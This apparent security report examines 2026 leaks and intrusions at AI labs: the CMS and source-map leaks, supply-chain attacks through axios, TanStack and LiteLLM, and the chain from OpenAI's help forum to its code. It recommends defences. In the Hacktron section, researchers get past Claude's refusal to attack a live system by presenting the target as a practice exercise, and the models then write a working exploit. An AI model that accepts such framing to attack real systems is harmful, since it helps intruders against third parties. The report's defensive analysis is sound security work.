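Five days earlier, on 26 March, Fortune had told Anthropic about a different leak. Anthropic wrote its blog posts in a content management system (CMS), software that stores and publishes a website's text and images. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Anyone with some technical knowledge could query the system for its files and download them without logging in, including files that no page on the website linked to.

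Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, counted nearly 3,000 such files for Fortune. Most seemed to be leftover logos, banners and pictures. The rest included an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave and a document about a private retreat for European chief executives at an English country house.

The most valuable file was a draft announcement of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos. The draft described a new tier of models, larger and more expensive than Anthropic's Opus models, and called Mythos "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*). It also set out a plan to give the model first to organisations that could use it to fix their own software. When Fortune asked, Anthropic confirmed that some customers were already testing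 it, so anyone who wanted early access to a powerful hacking tool now knew that customers' accounts might provide it.

Anthropic closed the public access the day Fortune contacted it. It blamed human error in configuring the CMS, said its AI tools had played no part, and described the material as early drafts unrelated to customer data or its core systems. That description is fair for most of the files, but it plays down the early disclosure of Mythos. Paz later found further evidence in the Claude Code leak that Anthropic was preparing to launch a model named Capybara, a name that also appeared in the draft.

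Nolan writes that Apple made a mistake similar to Anthropic's in late 2025, when it left debugging files active on its redesigned App Store website, which made the site's code readable in any browser. She adds that AI coding tools now make such mistakes easier to find, because they can write programs that search whole file stores for interesting names.

### A release procedure

Both of Anthropic's systems published anything not marked private, so the first step is to reverse that default. On npm, a developer can list the files that may go into a package, and npm then leaves out nearly everything else. The list should name individual files, because if Larch permits the whole "dist" folder and its bundler writes a source map there, the map will still be published. A CMS or cloud store should likewise keep each upload private until someone chooses to publish it.

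Larch should also turn off maps in the builds it releases. Its engineers can still get readable crash reports by uploading the maps privately to the service that collects the reports. The security company Penligent notes that Sentry, one such service, recommends this over hosting maps publicly.

The next step is to inspect the finished package. An npm command lists what a package would contain without publishing it, which NodeSource estimates takes about ten seconds. Comparing that list with the previous release makes a new 59.8-megabyte file easy to notice. Checking the code repository would not have been enough, because the source map did not exist until the build created it. Larch should also upload the exact package it inspected, because rebuilding the program could produce a package with different contents.

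Labs also need to scan for secrets at this stage. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) examined credentials exposed on public websites and found 84 percent of the exposures in JavaScript files. Of these, 62 percent were in bundles made by common build tools. Most of the exposed credentials were introduced during building or deployment, so a scan of the source code would have missed them. Testing the live website may miss them too, because, according to *Secrets That Survive Everything*, most tools that do this look for ways to break in and don't search the site's scripts for keys.

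A program can do most of this checking and block the release if it finds a problem. Xie built one called VibeGuard after the Claude Code leak. It runs between the build and the release, and checks for map files, private keys, missing exclusion rules and risky outside packages. It also checks whether the "sourcesContent" field in each map contains source code, since a map with only positions reveals far less. By default, VibeGuard blocks the release if any map contains source code.

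Xie tested VibeGuard on eight small invented projects. Seven of them, including an imitation of the Claude Code package, had planted faults, and one was clean. VibeGuard blocked the seven and passed the clean one. It found all 17 planted faults and raised two false alarms, both about missing exclusion rules. The test shows that the check is feasible, but it is weak evidence of how well VibeGuard would work on a real product, because Xie designed both the tool and the faults. Xie calls the perfect detection rate an upper bound.

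akitaonrails recommends a manual review before every release, but Cherny concluded from the leak that a manual step needed more automation. Claude Code changes often, and a reviewer who has to approve a long list of files for every update will soon stop reading it. It would be better to let the program block releases and to ask a person only when someone wants to add a file to the permitted list.

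File stores need a separate test, because a clean package can still contain the address of an open archive. For every storage address in the package and in the lab's inventory, someone should request a specific file from an outside machine without logging in. Penligent explains that R2, the Cloudflare storage service named in accounts of the Claude Code leak, doesn't show visitors a list of the files in a public store but serves a file to anyone who has its address. A refused request for a list therefore doesn't prove that the files are private. Anthropic's CMS was easier to search, because it returned information about its files to anyone who requested it.

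| Check | Would it have caught the leaks of March 2026? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| List permitted files | Both, if the CMS had also kept uploads private by default | Private text inside a permitted file, such as a prompt in the program itself |
| Inspect the finished package | The Claude Code map | Private material in a file with an ordinary name and size |
| Block map files | The Claude Code map | Maps that the bundler writes inside the program file, unless the check looks for them there |
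| Scan for secrets | Probably neither, if Anthropic is right that no credentials leaked | Keys in unusual formats; plans, names and research results |
| Request stored files without a login | The CMS files, and the archive if it was public | Addresses missing from the inventory; files that someone makes public after the test |

The last check needs repeating on a schedule, since a single changed setting can open a store between releases.

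### Why withdrawal does not undo a leak

Removing a package from npm stops new downloads from npm itself, but other companies run mirrors, which are copies of the registry, and old versions can persist there for years. SourcePulse's *claude_code_src* describes a reconstruction of Claude Code from a source map on a mirror run by the Chinese company Tencent. *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) ran a secret scanner over open-source Android projects and found 829,580 leaked secrets in 682 of them. It warned that attackers can get such secrets from archives of earlier versions indefinitely.

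Legal action also worked poorly. Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice under US copyright law for one repository and its copies. Because Anthropic claimed that most or all of the copies were infringing, GitHub disabled the entire network of about 8,100 repositories. Some held no leaked code. One developer's copy contained only a small edit of his own, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). The next day Anthropic asked GitHub to restore everything except the original repository and 96 named copies. cloudmagazin reports that the code still remained available on decentralised platforms, where no single company can remove it.

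Other developers rewrote the program in different languages. The best-known rewrite, Claw-Code, had over 100,000 copies on GitHub by 2 April. Copyright protects the code Anthropic wrote but not the ideas behind it, so a rewrite is harder to remove than a copy. But akitaonrails doubts that Claw-Code is fully independent, because its makers admit they studied the leaked source code.

A lab that has published something by mistake should withdraw it quickly but assume that others have kept copies. It should urgently search the leaked files for anything that still grants access, such as keys, internal addresses and links to other stores, and cancel or close it before someone else tries it. Takedown notices can wait until the lab has checked which copies contain its code.

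## Controlling outside code, build systems and signing keys

Much of the code in a lab's products comes from outside, so a lab can check everything it publishes and still install something harmful. This happened to OpenAI twice within six weeks in the spring of 2026.

### From a registry to the lab's repositories

Suppose Dana, the engineer at the invented lab Larch, adds a package for drawing charts to her project. Her package manager, the program that fetches code from the registry, downloads the package and everything it depends on, often hundreds of other packages. Until July 2026, npm's package manager also ran any setup scripts they included. Such a script runs with Dana's permissions, so it can read the tokens her tools store on disk. These tokens save her from logging in repeatedly, and one of them gives access to Larch's code store. Her hardware key doesn't prevent this, because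 the token proves she has already logged in.

If the script is malicious, it sends the token to an intruder, who can then copy every repository (a project's code and its history) that Dana can open. Any credentials in those repositories give the intruder further access. A build pipeline installs packages in much the same way, but often with more powerful credentials and nobody watching.

Some malware also spreads by itself. If Dana maintains public packages, it publishes poisoned versions of them in her name, and these infect whoever installs them next. One such campaign, Mini Shai-Hulud, began on 29 April 2026, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. The security company Socket suspects a group called TeamPCP of running it. By mid-May the campaign had poisoned more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, the Python registry, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*.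 One of the two was the official package of the French AI lab Mistral. TeamPCP makes money by selling what it steals or by working with extortion gangs, according to *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), Google's guidance on these attacks.

### The axios compromise

The first attack to reach OpenAI in 2026 came through axios, a JavaScript package that programs use to send requests over the web. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that axios is downloaded more than 100 million times a week. On 31 March, attackers published malicious versions of the package after tricking a lead maintainer out of his account. Vanderlee and Carrera attribute the attack to a North Korean group and say the malicious versions were removed from the npm registry within three hours of their release.

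During that time, an automated job that helps sign OpenAI's macOS apps downloaded one of the poisoned versions and ran it, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The job had access to the code-signing certificate for ChatGPT's desktop app and three other products. OpenAI replaced the certificate, although it concluded that the malware had probably failed to steal it, partly because of when the malware ran and when the job received the certificate.

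OpenAI traced the incident to two settings. The job identified one of its tools by a floating tag, a label that the tool's owner can move to different code, rather than by the fingerprint of one exact version. It also had no minimum age for new packages, so it would install a version published minutes earlier. OpenAI then sped up its rollout of a minimum age, better protection for the credentials in its pipeline, and software to check where new packages came from.

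### Six minutes at TanStack

TanStack is a family of free libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages, two of each. The attacker released them through the project's real release pipeline, without stealing a maintainer's password or npm token.

traeai's *Postmortem*, a copy of the account that Tanner Linsley published for TanStack that day, explains what trusted what. TanStack automatically tested how changes proposed by strangers would affect the size of its packages, and the test had to run the strangers' code. The test shared a cache, a store of files kept to save time, with the release pipeline. And npm accepted any package that arrived with a temporary token belonging to that pipeline.

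That morning the attacker proposed a change. The test ran the attacker's code, which left altered files in the shared cache, and within minutes the attacker emptied and closed the proposal. Almost eight hours later a maintainer approved an unrelated fix, which started the release pipeline. The pipeline loaded the altered files, and the code in them took the pipeline's temporary token and used it to publish the packages. TanStack's own tests failed during that run, so the pipeline never reached its normal publishing step. TanStack considered the failure lucky, since malware that left the tests working might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

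Outsiders found the attack. According to Appwrite, Socket says its scanner flagged every malicious version within six minutes. A researcher posted a public warning at about 19:50. TanStack had no alert for new releases of its own packages. It also couldn't remove most of the malicious versions itself, because npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that other packages depend on. It had to ask npm's staff to remove them, so people could install them for hours longer.

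### Two devices at OpenAI

The malware got onto two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), dated 13 May, says that the intruder accessed "a limited subset" of the repositories those employees could open and took some credentials, but no code or other information. OpenAI found no evidence that the intruder had used the credentials, reached customer data or altered its software. It isolated the devices, ended the employees' sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and hired an outside forensics firm.

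OpenAI was still rolling out its new settings 41 days after the axios incident, and the two devices "did not have the updated configurations that would have prevented the download". A gradual rollout is reasonable for a setting that can break people's work, but until it finishes, an attacker needs only one machine that still has the old settings. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend that staff and pipelines fetch packages from an internal store that holds new ones back, which depends less on individual machines. For this to work, the lab also has to block direct downloads from the public registries.

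The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS and Windows apps, and the page's Q&A also lists Android. The compromise of two people's devices therefore put most of the company's apps at risk. OpenAI did not say whether the certificates were among the stolen credentials, but it replaced them all as a precaution.

### Replacing a signing certificate

Replacing a certificate affects everyone who has the software. OpenAI had to re-sign its apps with new certificates and publish the new versions. It also checked its records for software that someone else might have signed with the old certificates, and found none. Users of its macOS apps had until 12 June to update. On that date OpenAI would fully revoke the old macOS certificate, after which macOS would block new downloads and first launches of apps signed with it.

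Revoking the possibly stolen certificate at once would have disrupted customers, so OpenAI left it valid for 30 days. Notarization, Apple's separate approval of each app, limited the risk because macOS checks for it too. OpenAI had arranged for Apple to refuse new approvals under the old certificate, so macOS would block a fake app unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

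According to OpenAI, the change also required business customers that allow only listed apps on their Macs to update their lists if they identified OpenAI's apps by the certificate's fingerprint.

This was the second replacement in five weeks. OpenAI had set 8 May, three days before the TanStack attack, as the date for revoking the macOS certificate exposed through axios. It then had to replace that certificate's replacement too. OpenAI has not explained how it stored the new certificates, but the sequence suggests that it had changed the key without fully changing which people and systems could access it.

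### LiteLLM, compromised twice

LiteLLM is a library that connects software to AI models from many companies through one interface. A running copy usually holds API keys for several of those companies, so it is a good target for credential thieves.

In March 2026, TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM through a security tool. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how the group first poisoned Trivy, a program that scans software for flaws, by moving its release labels to malicious code. LiteLLM's *Security Update* says that credentials stolen in that attack may have let the group publish directly to PyPI. G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) estimates that the malicious LiteLLM packages were available for only about 40 minutes, but that hundreds of thousands of systems may have downloaded them. Mercor, which supplies AI labs with training data,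 was among the victims. A developer noticed the attack because a mistake in the malware made it start endless copies of itself, which used up his computer's memory.

LiteLLM then built a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks. In October an attacker used that pipeline to publish another malicious version.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the key used in the October attack leaked on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a settings file in a public repository. It was the master key to a system that runs the company's AI agents. Staff noticed the leak quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. An attacker used it to enter the agent system on 10 October, 136 days after the leak.

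There the attacker found a token that let agents propose changes to LiteLLM's code. It belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub account, so it gave access to every repository. The attacker used it to steal tokens from two engineers. On 21 October, the attacker pointed the release pipeline at "Berri-AI", a lookalike of the real repository, "BerriAI".

A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and could therefore do both steps alone. The old rule might have stopped the release, although an attacker with the owner's permissions might have found a way to change it.

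Overwriting the file in May had left the key working. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, made a similar mistake after the TanStack attack. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company thought it had replaced every exposed credential on 11 May but had missed one. Someone used it to copy all of Grafana's repositories and then demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay. Both companies responded quickly but incompletely, so after a leak a lab should test each old credential to confirm that it no longer works. If an infected machine is still running, staff should isolate it before replacing any credentials, or the malware may steal the new ones.

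### Pinned versions

Pinning a package means installing one exact version until someone changes the pin. This protects against most new poisoned releases. In March, LiteLLM said that one deployment method for its product was unaffected by the attack because it used pinned packages. Tools in the build pipeline need pins too, and a floating tag isn't enough because it can be moved to different code, as OpenAI and Trivy's users found out.

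The strongest pin includes a fingerprint of the contents, because a version number alone doesn't prove that the files are unchanged. PyPI has reduced this risk since July 2026 by refusing new files for any release more than 14 days old. Pins still didn't protect TanStack, because its pipeline had a list of pinned versions but loaded the altered files from a cache without checking them against the list. Release builds should therefore start with an empty cache, or at least one that outsiders' code can't write to.

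Turning off setup scripts also helps, and npm's package manager has done so by default since version 12, released in July 2026. But doing so won't stop malware that runs later, such as the code in the poisoned Mistral package, which ran when a program loaded the package.

### Why valid provenance did not help

Provenance is a signed record of where and how a package was built. Checking it can confirm that a package came from the project's own repository and pipeline. In the axios attack, a thief published from a stolen account. A provenance check should catch this kind of attack if the project normally supplies these records and the user's software requires them.

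The poisoned TanStack packages passed this test. GDS K S's *TanStack shipped a postmortem for the 42-package npm compromise* notes that they carried valid provenance. The records correctly showed that TanStack's pipeline had produced the packages, but they couldn't show that the pipeline had loaded files left by a stranger. In August, Mini Shai-Hulud produced ten malicious versions of another npm package, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

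LiteLLM had a similar experience. After March, it added provenance so that users could confirm a release came from the company (LiteLLM, 2026). In October, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026).

Stricter checks could catch some of these attacks. Comparing the exact name of the source repository might have revealed the extra hyphen in "Berri-AI", if the record included it. TanStack suggested looking for packages published by an unexpected step of the pipeline, which would have exposed its own attacker. Provenance is worth requiring, but a package with valid provenance should still have to pass a lab's other checks.

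### Short-lived credentials and protected signing keys

Vanderlee and Carrera recommend that credentials for automated systems expire within minutes and that staff's personal tokens last at most seven days. A seven-day limit would have disabled LiteLLM's master key on 3 June, over four months before the attacker used it, even though everyone forgot to revoke it.

Token expiry helps less when the attacker is already inside the pipeline. The token stolen from TanStack was short-lived, but the malware used it during the same run. Narrow permissions matter more in that situation. LiteLLM's agents only needed to propose changes, but their token could change everything the company had on GitHub.

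Vanderlee and Carrera recommend keeping signing keys in a dedicated vault or a hardware security module, a device that signs software on request without revealing the key. If OpenAI had kept all its keys in such devices, an intruder who copied the repositories would have found no certificates to steal, and the company could probably have avoided replacing its certificates a second time. But an intruder who controls the pipeline can still use the device to sign malware. A person should therefore approve each release from a separate device. LiteLLM had required roughly this until that week in October.

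Since November, LiteLLM has used "keyless" signing, in which the pipeline proves its identity and receives a temporary certificate for each release. LiteLLM therefore no longer stores a permanent signing key that could be stolen. Keyless signing would not have prevented the October release, because the attacker got the real pipeline to sign it.

### Waiting before installing

A minimum age, also called a cooldown, makes a package manager ignore any version published too recently. The method relies on someone else finding malware in a new version first, so its value depends on how quickly they find it.

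In the TanStack case, a machine with no minimum age could install the first poisoned versions at 19:20 on 11 May. Grafana Labs' machines were running the malware by 19:21. With a one-hour minimum, the versions would have become available at 20:20. Researchers had published a warning by then, but TanStack did not start marking the versions as unsafe until about 21:00, so an automatic update would still have installed them. With a 24-hour minimum, the versions would not have become available until 19:20 on 12 May. By then, TanStack had warned the public, issued a formal security advisory and asked npm to remove the files.

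Other attacks followed a similar course:

| Compromise | How quickly others caught it |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | PyPI had the packages for about 40 minutes |
| axios, March 2026 | npm had the versions for less than three hours |
| TanStack, May 2026 | A public warning came after about 30 minutes, but removal took hours |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | A researcher reported it after 27 minutes; PyPI blocked it after about an hour and three quarters |

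A 24-hour wait, the minimum Vanderlee and Carrera recommend for JavaScript packages, would probably have been enough in all four cases. In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot, its tool that proposes updates automatically. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 well-known attacks between 2018 and 2026, in which a cooldown could have filtered out most of the malicious versions. It also warns that waiting does little against a compromised build system or a backdoor that stays dormant. The first part of that warning seems too broad, since a cooldown works if someone notices the malware before it ends. TanStack's build system was compromised, and a day's wait would still have worked.

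*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects and found that 135 had adopted Dependabot's cooldown by the end of April 2026. Among those that kept it and set a general delay, about two thirds of the settings were for seven days. Another project had misspelled the setting's name, so its cooldown did nothing. Old package managers can also ignore a minimum age without warning. Larch should therefore try to install a package published that morning and confirm that the attempt fails.

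Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns turn everyone who doesn't wait into an unwitting tester. If every user waited a week, he suggests, nobody would be left to discover the malware. The four attacks partly support this. The March attack on LiteLLM was exposed when a victim's computer crashed, but Socket's scanner examined the TanStack packages without relying on a victim. Researchers' scanners would still work if everyone waited, though they might miss malware that shows up only on a real user's machine. A large lab can contribute by scanning new packages itself while it waits.

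### What waiting costs

A minimum age also delays the security fixes that come with new versions. Attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. AI has made this much faster. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how a researcher named Anand used a language model to turn security fixes for React, a widely used web framework, into a working attack in half an hour. Experienced specialists used to need days. LiteLLM now sends its most serious fixes privately to customers before publishing them because, it says, a public fix can give attackers "an immediate blueprint".

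For most projects, a few days' wait is small compared with the delays they already have. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long projects using Maven, a registry for Java code, took to adopt releases that fixed known flaws. The median was 110.6 days for projects with no sign of Dependabot and 10.4 days for those that had set it up to propose every new version. Dependabot may not explain the whole difference, since diligent teams may be more likely to use it. But even if a three-day cooldown added three full days to the shorter median, the result would be 13.4 days, still far below 110.6.

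Waiting to install updates does more harm to a lab that would otherwise install urgent fixes within hours, especially on systems that anyone on the internet can reach. Late updates are a danger for labs, as an unpatched image library on OpenAI's public forum showed. Dependabot exempts security updates from its default wait, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The exemption applies only once someone has published an advisory about the flaw, so a fix released without one still waits. A minimum age set in the package manager may also block a fix that Dependabot has already proposed. Some package managers, including uv for Python, allow exceptions for single packages (Willison, 2026).

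A lab could reasonably make ordinary updates wait one to three days and let urgent fixes through as soon as someone has read the change and confirmed that it repairs a known flaw. The process for urgent fixes needs at least as much protection as the one for ordinary updates, because an attacker would want a poisoned version treated as urgent. LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule in October partly to get bug fixes out faster.

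## Keeping public websites apart from staff accounts

A website that holds no secrets can still give attackers access to a lab's code if staff log in to it with the same identity they use for more important systems. In July 2026, three researchers started from an image upload on OpenAI's public help forum, took over employees' accounts, and used one of them to propose a change to the company's internal code.

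### What a website receives at login

Suppose a lab called Larch opens a help forum for its customers. Another company runs the forum on its own machines, and visitors log in with a button marked "Sign in with Larch". When Dana clicks it, the forum sends her browser to Larch's login system. That system checks who she is, or finds that she has already logged in that day, and sends her browser back to the forum with a token instead of her password.

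The token is a short signed message that normally identifies the person, the service it is meant for and the time it expires. It may also list what the service can do on the person's behalf. A forum needs only a number that lets it recognise Dana next time and attach her posts to her account. If the token carries wider permissions, the forum can also fetch her files or act for her elsewhere. And if other services don't check which service a token was meant for, the forum could present Dana's token to them and be treated as Dana.

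An intruder who controls the forum can misuse every identity it receives. The intruder can also change the forum's pages to send visitors' browsers back to the login system. If that system doesn't properly check where it sends its responses, the intruder may be able to log in to other services as those visitors.

The forum is a new node on Larch's graph. If its logins work only on the forum, it leads to none of the assets already on the graph. If they also work elsewhere, its blast radius includes Dana's login and the six nodes it still reaches after the clean-up.

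SSO is still worth having because it lets a lab require a hardware key for every service and close all of a person's accounts in one place when they leave. But a login from a forum shouldn't give the same access as a login to the code store.

### From the help forum to OpenAI's code

The researchers, Harsh Jaiswal (known online as rootxharsh), Mohan Pedhapati (s1r1us) and Rahul Maini (iamnoooob), work for Hacktron, a small firm in India according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They described the attack in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's forum ran on software made and hosted by a company called Discourse, and it accepted "Sign in with OpenAI". The researchers suspected that controlling the forum would let them reach other OpenAI services through that login, so they looked for a way into the forum.

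| Link in the chain | What trusted what | What the researchers gained |
|---|---|---|
| Image handling | The forum passed some uploaded photos to a widely used image library with a known flaw | Control of the forum |
| Login system | OpenAI's login system gave a service that accepted its logins a way into users' other accounts | Several employees' accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
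| Connected code access | GitHub accepted requests from Codex as coming from the employee who had connected it | Access to internal repositories |
| Internal repository | The repository accepted a proposed change from that employee's Codex | A harmless pull request |

A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the code. A fix for the image library already existed, but the forum's version did not yet include it.

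The login flaw did the most damage and is the least understood part of the chain. rootxharsh and colleagues call it a misconfiguration, and The Hacker News reports that OpenAI has not publicly described it. Hacktron stressed that the flaw had nothing to do with Discourse, according to KIberblick's *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (2026), a German report that checked Hacktron's account against the published security advisories. An attacker who controlled any other service with an OpenAI login would have had the same access, so moving the forum off Discourse would not have solved the problem.

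The researchers began examining the forum's image uploads on 23 July. They had control of the forum by 06:00 UTC on 25 July and reported the problem to OpenAI between 08:00 and 10:00. That afternoon they took over an employee's account, opened the pull request to prove their access, and stopped testing at about 15:30, less than 72 hours after they began. OpenAI confirmed a fix at 22:49, about 14 hours after the report.

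The SiliconANGLE article *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) dates these events to 23 and 24 June. That appears to be a mistake, because Hacktron's own timeline has only July dates, and OpenAI's forum lists a thread from 27 July titled "The OpenAI Developer Community Forum is back!"

On 1 September OpenAI paid the researchers a $6,500 bounty for the login flaw alone. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, considered this small beside the value of the access. OpenAI's bounty programme explicitly excluded the forum because Discourse hosted it, so the company had not invited anyone to test the site where this attack began.

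### What was within reach

The pull request concerned only a README, a file that describes a project, and the researchers chose a proof that did not require reading any code. Deutscher reports that unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal the repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". If so, a thief could have used a help forum to reach some of the company's most valuable knowledge without accessing the weights. Staff can also connect ChatGPT and Codex to Slack and email, so those might have been exposed too. The flaw affected anyone who logged in to the forum, not only staff.

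Trent describes the pull request as proof of a "write path" into OpenAI's code. This is true in a limited sense, because a reviewer could still have rejected the change. But many companies run automatic tests on a proposed change before anyone reviews it. TanStack's attacker used such a test to plant files that later got into a release. The researchers did not report trying anything similar, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its pipeline would have been vulnerable.

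### What Claude did and what the people did

On 23 July, Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to examine the forum software, and the model found that the software's image library lacked a security fix. The next day it wrote an attack that worked only with a standard memory protection turned off, and it failed to get past that protection in several more sessions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening. Given the same problem, it produced a working attack on a test machine within three hours, then adapted the attack to the kind of system Discourse uses. Hacktron confirmed by the next morning that the adapted version worked.

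The researchers chose OpenAI as a target, suspected that the forum's login would give them further access, and noticed that some images took an unusual route. Trent also credits them with finding the login flaw. Claude at first refused to attack a live system, so the researchers disguised the target as a practice exercise. They also decided how to prove their access and when to stop. Hacktron wrote that "skilled human guidance remained important" and that the hacking was not completely autonomous.

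The 72 hours also don't include all of the work, because the team had started researching frontier AI companies a few months earlier and already knew OpenAI's services well. Even so, three people working for three days is well within the effort RAND assumes for an SL2 attacker, which is one capable person working for several weeks. A lab that meets SL2 should probably be able to stop an attack on this scale.

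Hacktron then looked for the same kind of flaw elsewhere. *HEIF Heist*, its page on the wider campaign, lists Slack, Meta and GitHub's product for companies among the affected services. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or a similar model, Hacktron took about one to three days to go from first probing a target to controlling it. According to Trent, the AI usage for the campaign cost under $3,000, which excludes the researchers' time. Some attempts needed thousands of uploaded images and repeatedly crashed the targets' image software. As far as Hacktron knows, only Shopify noticed.

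Claude made the first step of the attack, breaking into the forum, much easier. It did not create the login flaw, and a team with another way into the forum could have used that flaw without AI. But a lab can no longer rely on attackers being unwilling to spend weeks on a minor website, because the attack may now take only a few days.

Hacktron recommends turning off the affected image formats where a site doesn't need them, or processing images in a short-lived, isolated environment. Discourse added such isolation within days. KIberblick also suggests monitoring for repeated crashes in image software. These measures make a forum harder to take over, but a lab should still design its logins assuming that someone will eventually succeed.

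### The 2023 theft of staff messages

In July 2024, Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

Executives told staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

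Some employees feared that if one person could do this, China could too, and they questioned how seriously OpenAI took security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical programmes at the company, later sent the board a memo arguing that it was doing too little to stop foreign states from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said the dismissal was political. The company said his security concerns had not caused it and disagreed with his description of the incident.

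The executives judged the theft mainly by whose personal or business data the hacker had taken, and by that standard it was minor. But algorithmic insights are valuable to states even if a private thief steals them first, because the thief can sell or publish them. The employees had the better argument on that point, although the public evidence doesn't show how useful the stolen details were.

OpenAI has not explained how the hacker got in, so the case is weak evidence about which login design would have helped. It does show why staff chat, like the code store, should never be accessible through a forum login.

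### Coding agents as access paths

To act on an engineer's behalf, a coding agent needs some of the engineer's access to the code. A speaker at an event hosted by OpenAI said the first public version of Codex read a repository, decided what to change and opened a pull request. An attacker who takes over the engineer's account on the agent can use the agent's access without stealing a GitHub password.

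Attackers could also reach the same connection through a flaw in Codex. Codex runs each task in a container, a separate working environment that copies the repository and proves its identity to GitHub with a short-lived token (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The security company BeyondTrust found that Codex mishandled the names of branches, which are parallel versions of the code, and that this could expose the token. BeyondTrust told OpenAI on 16 December 2025, and OpenAI released a first fix within a week, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026). The token's short life offered limited protection because, as SecurityWeek notes, an automated attack could use it before it expired.

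The Hacker News reports two more cases from 2026. A working but malicious web interface for Codex, with over 29,000 downloads a week, sent its users' login tokens to an attacker for about a month. Zenity Labs also found that one click on a link could create a new ChatGPT agent with an employee's access and its approvals turned off. OpenAI fixed this by 8 June. In September, Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) described a flaw, since fixed, that let a malicious page or file run code with the user's permissions.

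None of these attacks needed the help forum. Fixing the login flaw closed one route to the connected code, but the agent's permissions determine what an intruder can get through any other route.

Frontier labs have a particular problem here because their staff use the labs' own products. If Larch's engineers connect the code store to ordinary customer accounts, the customer login system also protects Larch's source code. Larch probably designed that system so that millions of people could sign in easily.

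### Separate identities for community sites

The simplest precaution is to give the forum its own accounts, which no other service accepts. Larch's staff would answer questions there under a community account, and their work identity would never reach the forum. Trent recommends the same separation after the OpenAI case. Separating everyone's accounts is better than separating only the staff's, which would leave customers who use the forum exposed to a flaw like OpenAI's.

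To test this, Larch can set up a copy of the forum, give a tester full control of it and have someone log in as an invented employee. The tester then tries to reach the employee's chat, code and AI accounts, and every attempt should fail. Testing only from an ordinary visitor's account would miss the problem, because the danger comes from someone controlling the site itself.

Separate accounts give staff and customers another login to remember, and people may reuse a password. Customers also need to know that a reply comes from a real employee, so Larch has to mark staff accounts and remove the mark when someone leaves, which the central login system would have done automatically. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a forum, but they would be harder to justify for a service that staff use all day.

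### Logins that work for one service only

If a site accepts the main login, each token should name the one service it is for, and every other service should reject it. The common standards for web logins already include a field for this, but it only helps if each service checks it. The login system must also refuse any request from the site for a token that works on another service.

Larch can test this by taking the token that the forum receives for an invented employee and presenting it to every other Larch service. It should repeat the test automatically whenever someone changes the login system or adds a service. It should take the list of services from the asset inventory, since a forgotten old service may be the one that doesn't check.

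Users barely notice this restriction because their browsers can still fetch a new token for each service in the background, although some products that now share a session would have to stop sharing it. Most of the work falls to engineers, who must register each service separately and find older programs that pass tokens between themselves. Of the four measures, this one therefore offers the most protection for the effort. But a flaw in the login system itself can defeat it, because that system issues the tokens. Since OpenAI hasn't described its flaw, nobody outside the company can tell whether this check would have stopped Hacktron.

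### Fresh proof before access to code

A lab can also require staff to prove their identity again before they open code, even if they are already logged in. Larch could ask Dana to touch her hardware key when she connects her coding agent to the code store, and again whenever someone uses her agent account from a new device. An intruder who had taken over the account would not have the key. In the OpenAI case, a check like this would probably have stopped the attack from going beyond the employees' accounts, provided the code store did not rely on the flawed login system to verify the key. The code store should verify the key separately.

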